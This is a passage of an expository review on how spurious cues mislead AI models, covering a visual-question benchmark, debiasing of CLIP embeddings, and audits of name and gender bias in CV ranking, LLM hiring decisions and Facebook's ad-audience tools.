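Experimenters can control artificial pictures, but such pictures do not show which distractors mislead models in practice. The SpuriVerse benchmark instead starts from 11,225 ordinary visual questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Escaping the SpuriVerse*). For example, a model might answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

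GPT-4o first suggested which errors were caused by distractors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these suggestions. For each, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected distractor and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the distractor lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

On the original 124 photographs, fifteen models scored between 15% and 38%, compared with 41% for random guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on random questions from the same sources. The scores on the photographs are low partly because Yang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. A model that makes similar errors will also score below chance, so the scores do not measure how often distractors mislead models in ordinary use. OpenAI's o3, which was not used to select the questions, scored 29% on the photographs and 50%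 on the generated pictures with distractors, compared with 85% on the random questions.

Telling GPT-4o to look out for distractors raised its accuracy on the photographs from 16% to 42%, while asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25%. Finetuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures with some distractors and tested it on others, and its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35% to 78%.

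But the finetuned model's accuracy on the random questions fell from 81% to 67%. The suggested explanation is that models rely on these shortcuts for much of their ordinary performance. Another possibility is that the model learned to reject the most obvious answer, which was misleading in all the finetuning pictures. Mixing in random questions made the drop smaller, but accuracy on the distractor photographs then rose only to 65%. The fifteen models all predate the current generation, so their scores reflect the state of the field in 2025.

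### Comparing frozen embeddings

Classifying by comparing embeddings also works well on average. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations to sort everyday concepts into categories. Comparing each concept with a category's average was about 91% accurate, and comparing it with individual examples was about 87%. We can infer little from these overall accuracies about performance on rare combinations, where the discriminant and a distractor point to different labels.

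*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) examines rare combinations of car, background and object in UrbanCars, a set of edited photographs. The task is to distinguish urban cars from country cars. Urban cars usually appear against an urban background beside an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars against a country background beside an object such as a cow. The background and the added object are distractors.

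The researchers used CLIP, a model trained to place the embedding of a picture close to that of its caption. They froze the model, leaving its weights unchanged. Pairs of pictures with the same kind of car and the same background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the kind of car lowered it to 0.584. A picture of an urban car in a city is therefore about as similar to one of a country car in a city as to one of an urban car in the country.

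The closest pairs are more revealing than the averages, because a classifier is most likely to confuse pictures that lie close together. Mertia and colleagues took all 16 million pairs made of one urban and one country car, then selected the 986 pairs above a similarity threshold:

| What the two pictures share | All pairs | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither distractor | 81.9% | 5.2% |
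| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Added object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both distractors | 0.9% | 47.6% |
| At least one distractor | 18.1% | 94.8% |

If 95% of cars have the usual background for their class, an urban and a country car share a background only when exactly one of them is an exception, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of all such pairs. The same calculation applies to the added object, and 0.095², or 0.9%, of all pairs share both distractors. Sharing both is about 50 times as common among the most similar pairs.

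Classifying images by cosine similarity to a written description of each class gave 50% accuracy overall and 0% on the worst group, in which both distractors point to the wrong class. A classifier that used only the scene would also get 50% if every combination were equally common in the test set. The wording of the descriptions may contribute to the errors, since "urban" can describe the scene as well as the car.

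A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 81.2% overall and 38.7% on the worst group. The embeddings therefore contain information about the car that direct comparison does not use. But the training pictures had the same spurious correlations, so the linear classifier still relied on the distractors.

### Why correcting one distractor can strengthen another

When two distractors both predict the label, removing one makes the other more useful to the classifier. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the background and the added object each match the class in 95% of training pictures, and the visible features of the car indicate the right class in 90%. The three clues err independently, and a linear classifier fits the labels by least squares:

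| Clue | Weight with all three clues | Weight without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Background | 0.42 | removed |
| Added object | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Suppose an image shows an urban car in a city beside a cow, and the car's features correctly indicate its class. With all three clues, the background and the object cancel, so the car's features determine the result, and the score for the right class is +0.20. Without the background, the score is 0.32 − 0.67 = −0.35, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Removing the background therefore harms the group in which only the object is misleading.

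Several methods try to remove distractors from CLIP's embeddings by describing the distractors in words. One of them, PRISM, prompts a language model to list irrelevant attributes that are likely to accompany each class. It then generates descriptions of scenes with those attributes and learns to suppress the corresponding directions in the embeddings. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier trained on PRISM's corrected embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 3.2%, compared with 38.7% without correction. Two similar methods reached 8.1% and 11.3%.

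The language model could predict that country cars often appear against country backgrounds, but it had no basis for predicting which objects the dataset's creators had pasted in. Mertia and colleagues therefore gave PRISM correct descriptions of both distractors. With these descriptions, worst-group accuracy rose to 17.7% for PRISM and 21.0% for a simpler version, but both methods still performed worse than no correction.

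Mertia and colleagues point out that the directions for the background and the added object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction leaves about 81% of the length of the other (√(1 − 0.58²)), which the classifier can rely on. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, however, because removing one direction would leave all of the other if they did not overlap, and removing both should work in either case.

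They also suggest that suppressing several directions removes information about the class itself. This explanation fits the results better. With the correct descriptions, PRISM's overall accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 81.2% for uncorrected embeddings. The words for an urban scene probably share a direction with the words for an urban car, so removing one may damage the other.

### Learning a better measure of similarity

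Mertia and colleagues' own method does not need names for the distractors. It uses the fact that very similar pictures from different classes usually share one. The method learns a single matrix W that converts each embedding x into a new one, Wx, in four steps:

1. Find pairs of training pictures that have different class labels but a cosine similarity above a threshold. On UrbanCars, these are the 986 pairs in the table.
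2. Sample about as many pairs that have the same class label but a similarity below another threshold.
3. Start with a W that changes nothing, then adjust it to push the pairs from different classes apart and pull the pairs from the same class together.
4. Fix W and classify the converted embeddings, either by cosine similarity to the written descriptions or with a newly trained linear classifier.

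A pair with cosine similarity s after conversion adds max(0, s − m₁) to the loss if its classes differ and max(0, m₂ − s) if they match, where m₁ and m₂ are target similarities. A pair stops affecting W once it reaches its target. Two cars that share a background and an object can move apart only if W gives more weight to what distinguishes them, including the kind of car. Some same-class pairs have different distractors, so pulling them together makes the distractors count for less. W thus plays the same role for an embedding as the attention weights do in Nosofsky's model.

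In the main results table, the linear classifier and cosine similarity both reach a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%, averaged over three runs, with an overall accuracy of about 90%. The best competing method reached 61.3% on the worst group. A separate run of the linear classifier in the supplement reached 83.9%, which is reasonably close. For cosine similarity, the supplement reports only 66.1%, 15 points below the main table, so that result is less certain. The worst group also appears to be small, since all the single-run accuracies are multiples of 1/62, which suggests 62 test pictures.

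Both kinds of pair are necessary. In a single run with the linear classifier, worst-group accuracy was 48.4% with only the pairs from different classes and 6.5% with only the pairs from the same class.

The method still needs exceptions in the training data. If every urban car appeared in a city and every country car in the country, no pair from different classes would share a background, so the method could not use similar pairs to identify the background as a distractor. Other learners face the same limit when cues do not conflict. The results on BFFHQ, a dataset of faces classified by age with a demographic distractor, are consistent with this limit. Worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier was 84.0% when 0.5% of the training faces were exceptions and 95.9% when 5% were.

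Correction also helps less when the original embeddings are better. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier trained on uncorrected embeddings from DINOv3, a model that learns from images alone, had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. The learned map raised this only to 83.9%, the same accuracy it reached with CLIP in the supplement's comparison. A developer who can choose the encoder may therefore gain as much by replacing CLIP as by correcting it.

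How a model compares images with descriptions also affects how much the background influences it. An image generator can classify a picture by adding noise to it and testing which description best helps predict that noise. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. When the background texture was changed, the generator's accuracy fell from 91% to 72%, while CLIP's fell from 98% to 90%. The generator adds up its errors over the whole image, so a large background contributes more to the score than a small object.

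## Ranking job applicants by embedding similarity

An employer can rank CVs by comparing their embeddings with that of the job description, much as CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed several companies that use language models in hiring and based the tests in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* on what they learned. In these tests, an embedding model ranks the CVs and a language model then summarises the top-ranked ones.

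### From a CV to the shortlist

Wilson and Caliskan ranked CVs in five steps:

1. Add an instruction to the job description, asking for CVs that satisfy the requirements.
2. Give the job description and each CV to an embedding model, cutting long texts at 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Scale every embedding to length 1 and take the dot product of the two, which is then their cosine similarity.
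4. Repeat this with ten differently worded instructions and average the results.
5. Sort the CVs by similarity and keep the top 10%.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, describe a variant that they consider representative of current matching systems. A language model first rewrites each CV under fixed headings, such as role, skills and education, and the embedding model receives only the rewritten text. There is no heading for the name, so it can affect the score mainly by changing what the language model writes. In Wilson and Caliskan's procedure, the embedding model receives the name itself, at the start of the CV.

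A cutoff can turn a small difference in similarity into a large difference in outcome. Suppose the scores in a pool follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a certain kind of name lowers a CV's score by 0.004. If 10% of the other applicants pass the cutoff, only 6.9% of those with such names do.

### How a name or a word ending enters the score

Changing the name on a CV can change how an embedding model represents the rest of the text, because attention makes each word's representation depend on other words in the CV.

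Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, traced this effect in ColBERTv2, a search model that keeps a separate embedding for every token. The score of a document is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the query and dⱼ that of the j-th token in the document. Each query token contributes the value of its best match, so an auditor can see which contributions a new name changes. In one example, the query asked for an experienced doctor and the document was a one-sentence profile. With the name Neha, the score was 0.25 lower than with the name Jasmine. The contribution of "doctor" was 0.011 higher and that of "who" was 0.030 lower, so the total conceals changes in opposite directions.

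In languages with grammatical gender, the applicant's sex can affect words throughout a CV. A man might describe himself in French as a "consultant expérimenté" and a woman as a "consultante expérimentée". Removing the name would leave these endings in place.

### Three embedding models and 120 names

Wilson and Caliskan tested e5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all derived from the language model Mistral-7B. The models' developers had trained them to place a query close to relevant texts and far from irrelevant ones. As of April 2024, they were the best open models with at least a billion parameters on a standard set of retrieval tasks.

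The main experiments combined the 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions with 80 first names, 20 for each combination of race and sex. Another 40 White names served for a later comparison. Testing each model on each of the nine occupations gave 27 tests, which checked whether the selected CVs were evenly divided between two groups of names:

| Names compared | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
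|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black female and Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White female and Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White female and White male | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

White names therefore had the advantage in 23 of the 27 tests. The 8.6% for Black names does not correspond to a whole number of tests, but Wilson and Caliskan mention a preference for Black names only in the e5 model, for secondary school teachers and miscellaneous managers, which suggests there were two such tests. The three tests that favoured female names all involved GritLM.

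Male names did better than female names overall, but female names were favored in more of the comparisons among Black names and among White names. The table counts significant tests, not the size of each difference, so these results may not contradict each other. Still, they make the overall male advantage less certain than the disadvantage of Black men.

The 85.1% also does not measure how much an applicant's chances change. For teachers, 20 CVs with 80 names each make 1,600 copies, and the procedure selects 160 of them for each of 52 job descriptions. With that many selections, a split of about 51% to 49% would be statistically significant. The test also treats the selections as independent, although the same names recur, so a few unusual names could produce an apparent difference between groups.

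Wilson and Caliskan checked that cosine similarity reflects relevance by comparing CVs without names. CVs from the same occupation as the job description were only 0.0437 more similar to it, on average, than CVs from other occupations. The difference was statistically significant in every occupation, but it separates accountants from teachers, for example, rather than good accountants from bad ones. The study ranked CVs within each occupation, where they are more alike and a small effect of the name can matter more. The data also didn't record which applicants could do the job, so the study measures the influence of names but not how well the models' rankings identify capable applicants.

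When Wilson and Caliskan reduced each CV to a name and a job title, more tests showed a significant difference, probably because the name made up more of the text. For sex, the share of significant tests rose from 63.0% to 85.2%. All of that increase came from tests that favoured female names, whose share rose to 33.3%. For race, the share favouring White names fell to 62.9% and the share favouring Black names rose to 33.3%. The CVs averaged 1,154 tokens before this extreme shortening, so the results do not show how a one-page CV would fare against a two-page one.

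### Which attribute was the distractor?

First names differ in more than the race and sex they suggest. A name may be common or rare, may consist of one token or several, and may have another meaning. Replacing the name changes all of these attributes together, so the experiment shows that the name is a distractor but not which of its attributes matters.

In the main experiments, the White names occurred about 5.5 times as often as the Black male names in DOLMA, a large collection of text. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio to reflect the relative sizes of the US White and Black populations. When they used the other 40 White names, which were about as frequent as the Black male names, Black names now had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

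Frequency therefore explains at least part of the original result, but not all of it, because matching the frequencies reversed the difference instead of removing it. The counts are also imperfect. Mistral's training data are not public, so DOLMA is only a substitute. Several names, such as May, Hope, Grant and Kenya, are also ordinary words or place names, which makes their counts much higher than their frequency as first names.

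Names with equal frequencies are better for testing whether a model responds to race, while names with realistic frequencies are better for predicting what happens to applicants. This is because a penalty on rare names harms a group whose names are rarer, even if the model does not respond to race.

The models also did not seem to have learned which groups usually do which job. Female names did best for engineers and for two sales and marketing occupations, but not for human resources workers. In the United States, women make up about 15% of engineers and about 77% of human resources workers. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male names as a general default. That explanation is less convincing for race, because the result reversed when the names were equally common.

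Seshadri and colleagues compared the effect of changing the name on a CV to one suggesting another race or sex with the effect of changing it to one from the same group. They tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral on 525 synthetic CVs, 1,175 CVs from a public dataset and 154 job postings. Their main measure, exclusion, is the share of top-ranked CVs that drop out of the top ranks after a change. When the new name suggested another race or sex, on average about 46% of the CVs in the top five dropped out of it.

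Changing to a name from the same group, matched for frequency, had a similar effect. Adding ten small typing errors or replacing line breaks with spaces generally caused less exclusion, but still a considerable amount. With Mistral's model, removing the line breaks pushed 73% of CVs out of the top five. Any random change will cause some exclusion, because CVs in the top five have much more room to fall than to rise. A high exclusion rate after a name change is therefore evidence of racial or sexual bias only if it exceeds the rate for harmless changes.

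Differences between opposite changes are better evidence of bias, because a model that reacted equally to every change would not produce them. With Mistral's model, changing a male name to a female one removed 63% of CVs from the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. The other three models were more sensitive when a female name became male. Seshadri and colleagues also added clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested an applicant's background. These additions raised exclusion by 16 percentage points when the suggested background changed from White to Black, but by only 3 points in the other direction.

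Kong also found that replacing a name with an invented string altered ColBERTv2's scores slightly more than replacing it with another name, with an average relative change of 0.137 against 0.114. Swapping numerals altered them by only 0.015. Kong tested just five pairs for each kind of change, used mostly synthetic profiles, and did not follow the model's official scoring procedure. An invented string suggests no race or sex, so the model's response to a changed name may be partly a response to unfamiliar text. But the replacement also removes a recognisable name, which could itself affect the score.

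### Grammatical gender in five languages

Testing gendered word endings avoids some of the problems with names. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, created a benchmark for Malt, a platform that connects freelancers with clients. The benchmark contains 4,019 synthetic profiles, 200 project descriptions and 200 short search queries. They wrote counterfactual twins for 669 of the profiles, changing only gendered pronouns, job titles and endings. They ranked each version against the same competitors, with eleven embedding models in five languages.

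One of their measures takes the cases in which at least one version reached the top ten and calculates how often both did. A value of 1 means that the change of gender never moved a profile into or out of the top ten. Another measure shows which version did better whenever the ranks differed, from −1 (always the masculine one) to 1 (always the feminine one). The results for seven of the models, using the project descriptions, were:

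| Model | Parameters (millions) | English | French | Spanish | German | Direction in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed, small | 33 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| E5, small | 118 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.93 |
| E5, base | 278 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.99 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 475 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 | −0.82 |
| E5, large | 560 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.96 |
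| Arctic Embed v2, large | 568 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 596 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.22 |

All eleven models scored 1.00 in English and Dutch, and profiles in those languages moved by less than half a place on average. In French, the base version of E5 moved profiles by 525 places on average, nearly always in favour of the masculine version. Most of these moves were far below the part of the list a recruiter would read, but the top ten was also unstable.

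The stability in English is weak evidence of fairness because English twins differ by a few pronouns at most, and Jouanneau and colleagues did not vary names. Their results are therefore compatible with the large effects of names in English CVs. The smallest Arctic model's perfect score in Spanish is also weak evidence, because its developers trained it mainly on English and it may be barely sensitive to Spanish endings.

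Model size did not predict stability. The large versions of E5 and Arctic Embed v2 have almost the same number of parameters, but only E5 strongly favoured masculine profiles. Arctic Embed v2 was also the best of the eleven models at finding suitable freelancers, so an employer can avoid a consistent preference for men without giving up accuracy. It was still sensitive to gender, moving French profiles by an average of 114 places, about equally in both directions.

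The distractor is easier to identify in this experiment than in the studies of names, because a reviewer checked that each pair of profiles differed only in gendered forms. But a consistent preference for the masculine version could have causes other than an association between men and competence. Jouanneau and colleagues point to an earlier finding that embedding models place feminine job titles further from their English translations than masculine ones. If a project description uses a masculine job title, the masculine profile also benefits from containing the same word.

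### Two audits by staffing-firm employees

Further training can change these effects in an embedding model. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, studied six embedding models that a hiring system might use. Yadav works for the staffing firm Randstad but did not test any of its systems. Using 99,000 biographies from 28 professions, Yadav mainly measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, and interpreted lower similarity as more gender bias.

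The average similarity was 0.776 for the base version of E5. It was 0.764 after training the model to separate relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones, a change that was not statistically significant. After knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs, the average fell to 0.599, and similarity fell in all 28 professions.

This does not establish that distillation increased bias, because the similarity between men's and women's biographies would also fall if the model placed all biographies further apart, including those of two women. When Yadav centred the embeddings at zero to account for such changes, the effect of distillation was unstable and sometimes reversed.

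A second test gave some support to the original interpretation. It measured whether a sentence was more similar to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicted the stereotype. After distillation, the model showed a small preference for stereotypes about professions (0.013) and gender (0.013), but its preference for stereotypes about race fell from 0.009 to about zero. Yadav did not rank any applicants, so it is unknown whether either change would affect who reaches a shortlist.

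Yashwant and colleagues measured rankings using 100 CVs that language models wrote for five jobs. The models also produced nine variants of each CV, with different signals of sex, origin, age, place of residence, languages and disability. For every variant, the changes in scores and in the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers had set, although some measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave borderline results.

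The shortlist result is less reassuring than it sounds because they ranked each variant's CVs only against each other. If a signal lowered every score in one variant by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same, but those applicants would lose places in a real, mixed pool. The score comparison could still detect such a penalty.

### Language models that answer yes or no

An employer can also give a language model a job posting and one CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model does not calculate the cosine similarity between the two texts, and its answer may depend on rules, resemblance or both. Such tests therefore show whether names still influence decisions when the method changes, but not how similarity-based classifiers behave.

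*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen language models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The models had to reply with a single word. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, output "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White applicants than for Black applicants. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

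Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference, though two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

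The paper attributes this shift to changes in how developers train models' behaviour after pretraining. That is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after this training, and the evidence for the earlier pattern comes from one model. The race gap can also understate how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 15% of pairs. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the White one, so most of the changed decisions cancel out in the average.

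These gaps are not directly comparable with Wilson and Caliskan's results. A gap of 2.12 points is a difference in the rate of positive answers, while 85.1% is the share of tests that found a significant difference of any size. The two numbers therefore don't show that embedding models are forty times as biased.

### Decision models and repeated runs

Some newer systems, called decision models, return a probability for each of several fixed answers without generating text. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni et al., 2026) compared two of them, JEV and Laya, with the language models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model judged 572 CVs on seven criteria, such as required skills and experience, and a fixed formula turned the judgements into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers then added one line to the top of a CV, giving either a name or an explicit statement of sex, ethnicity or origin.

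They also ran every model seven times on the unchanged CVs, to see how much the results varied without any new information:

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score between runs | Top-five CVs lost in an identical run | Top-five CVs lost after adding a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |

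On average, JEV scored CVs that gave Africa as the applicant's origin 0.37 points higher than those that gave North America, its largest difference between groups. CVs with Black names scored 0.24 points higher than those with White names, and CVs with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower. These differences were statistically significant, partly because JEV's scores vary so little between runs. But the study used only two names for most groups, so some of the differences may be due to the particular names.

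Neither GPT-6 model showed a significant difference between groups. For GPT-6 Luna, this is weak evidence of no difference, because the random variation was large enough to hide effects like JEV's. An applicant could also lose a place on Luna's shortlist just because the employer ran the program again.

Laya always gave the same answer to the same CV, but adding almost any line, including one that identified the applicant as male or White, lowered the CV's rank. The presence of an extra line was itself a distractor, much as Gemini-fast penalised CVs for having a name at all. Laya was also barely able to recognise suitable applicants. Given one suitable and one unsuitable CV, it ranked the suitable one higher about 52% of the time, compared with 63–65% for the other three models.

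### Names and the wording of CV summaries

A name can also affect an applicant after the ranking, when a language model summarises the CV for the recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models wrote of 1,073 synthetic CVs. Eight versions of each CV carried names typical of different combinations of race and sex. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

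Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences and usually little on the fourth sentence, but in a small share of cases the three open models described the same applicant quite differently. For example, the summary of one applicant for a chief executive's job mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed staff management and fiscal accountability as experience under a Black man's name.

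To see whether such differences matter, Nghiem and colleagues asked two language models to rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. They then calculated how often two versions of the same CV would fall on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6:

| Text that the judge received | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessing sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

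When the judges read the original CVs, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the assessing sentence, the differences between groups almost disappeared, but the name changed more individual decisions. Comparing group averages would miss this effect.

In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one. Changing the name mainly made a difference for CVs whose summaries were already unstable, and CVs that matched the job less well were generally more likely to have unstable summaries.

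## What happens when the attribute is deleted

Deleting a distractor is the most obvious remedy, but it may not change the results much. If an employer removes the names from all CVs, a screening program cannot respond to them. But applicants of the same sex or race often share other attributes, and a program that compares those attributes may still rank the applicants much as before.

### How the remaining attributes replace it

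Suppose a developer deletes sex from a set of applications but keeps several yes-or-no attributes, such as hobbies, that are weakly linked to it. Each attribute is "yes" for 70% of one sex and 30% of the other. A program compares a new applicant with one man and one woman from its records and picks the one who matches on more attributes, choosing at random if they tie. With one attribute, the program picks the person of the applicant's own sex 58% of the time. If the attributes vary independently within each sex, this rises to 83% with 20 attributes and 98% with 100.

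Random attributes make the closest match less informative, but weak proxies for sex together make applicants of the same sex look similar, even after sex itself is deleted. A male applicant's closest matches will therefore usually be men. If past managers mostly hired men, he will have more matches labeled "hired" than a female applicant will.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* that a trained model can also reconstruct the deleted attribute by combining the remaining ones, if this helps it predict the training labels. They measured how much difference deletion made in a large commercial system.

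### The audit of Facebook's audience tools

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of users, called the source audience, and found other users who resembled them. In 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing discrimination. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to use a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, employment and credit advertisements. The new tool ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests and zip code. Facebook had deleted several likely proxies along with the protected attributes.

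Both tools were available in late 2019, so the researchers could give them the same source audiences. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of sexes or ages. Each tool produced an audience of about 2.3 million users from each list. The researchers then showed both audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine and checked Facebook's figures on who had seen it.

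When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the Lookalike audience reached and 91.2% of the Special Ad audience reached. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Age also followed the source list with both tools, although a list of people over 65 produced a Special Ad audience that was up to six years younger on average.

Facebook did not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used a different method. They uploaded reference lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 White voters from North Carolina. From Facebook's estimates of audience size, they calculated what share of each reference list was in the audience that a tool had produced:

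| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Deleting the attributes did not reduce the racial skew. In repeated tests, audiences made from White voters were about equally skewed with both tools, and those made from Black voters were slightly more skewed with Special Ad Audiences. These estimates cover only voters in North Carolina, and most audience members probably lived elsewhere. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* also found racial skew with both tools in a separate test. The skew was greater when people on the source list had racially stereotypical names or zip codes.

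The skew by political affiliation was smaller than the skew by race, but it also persisted. A Lookalike audience built from a list of Democrats contained 51.6% of the Democrats and 31.8% of the Republicans on the reference lists. The Special Ad audience contained 42.2% and 25.8%, almost the same ratio.

The researchers also imitated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They made a source list of Facebook employees by generating possible company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real users. A job advertisement shown to the resulting Special Ad audience reached 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random users. The group it reached was also more male than Facebook's workforce, which the company reported was 63% men. This was a single experiment with one employer.

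Facebook can add further skew when it chooses which members of an audience see an advertisement. In the audience based on random users, men made up 66% of the people reached by an advertisement for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% of those reached by one for supermarket jobs.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) that it would retire Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment and credit ads. A settlement with the Justice Department that June also required Meta to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Special Ad Category* page, developers can no longer create these audiences in version 15.0 or later of its advertising interface.

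Under the same settlement, Meta developed the Variance Reduction System to reduce differences in race and sex between a housing ad's target audience and the people who see it. The 2019 settlement had required Facebook's tool to ignore demographic attributes, but the new system has to measure them. Meta estimates race for groups of users with a method based on surnames and places of residence, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). An outside reviewer had issued five reports on the system by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026.

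### Traces of sex in edited CVs

An attribute is harder to delete from a text than from a table, because almost any word can be a proxy for it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with two versions of each biography. One version was scrubbed of names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of sex.

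The researchers converted the biographies into embeddings with nine models, then trained small networks to predict each applicant's sex from the embedding and structured information such as education and experience. The networks were right for 97–99.5% of the original biographies and 75–80% of the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large retained the most information about sex after scrubbing.

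Scrubbing the biographies had a more encouraging effect on hiring scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained networks to predict suitability scores that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased by sex. With the original biographies, women took 19 to 25 of the top 100 places, depending on the embedding model. With the scrubbed biographies, the less common sex took 40 to 48.

The dataset also contains unbiased scores, which show who should have been in the top 100. Networks trained on the original biographies found 35–47% of the women who belonged there, and those trained on scrubbed biographies found 61–71%. The figure for men fell from 90–98% to 78–86%. Scrubbing therefore removed much of the imbalance, even though a classifier could still identify the sex of most applicants. Some of the improvement may instead come from how the researchers tuned the networks, since they usually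 gave fairness more weight with the scrubbed biographies.

A language model that writes a CV can also leave traces of the applicant's sex in it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, and language models wrote a CV for every pair. Men and women had the same profiles, so any systematic difference between their CVs came from the names.

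The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and merged the masculine and feminine forms of job titles. A logistic regression based on individual words still predicted whether the original name was male or female, with an accuracy of 82.5% for CVs generated by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B. It could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with an accuracy of 50–52% for the same three models.

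The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often under women's names. Under men's names, GPT-4o-mini more often used a gendered alternative, "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau". The editing step had merged these two words with each other but not with "Fachkraft". Merging all three would remove this clue, but a developer would first have to notice it. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt, which would prevent such traces. They did not test whether a screening program would use the traces, so their results show only a risk of discrimination.

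### Why deletion can lower accuracy

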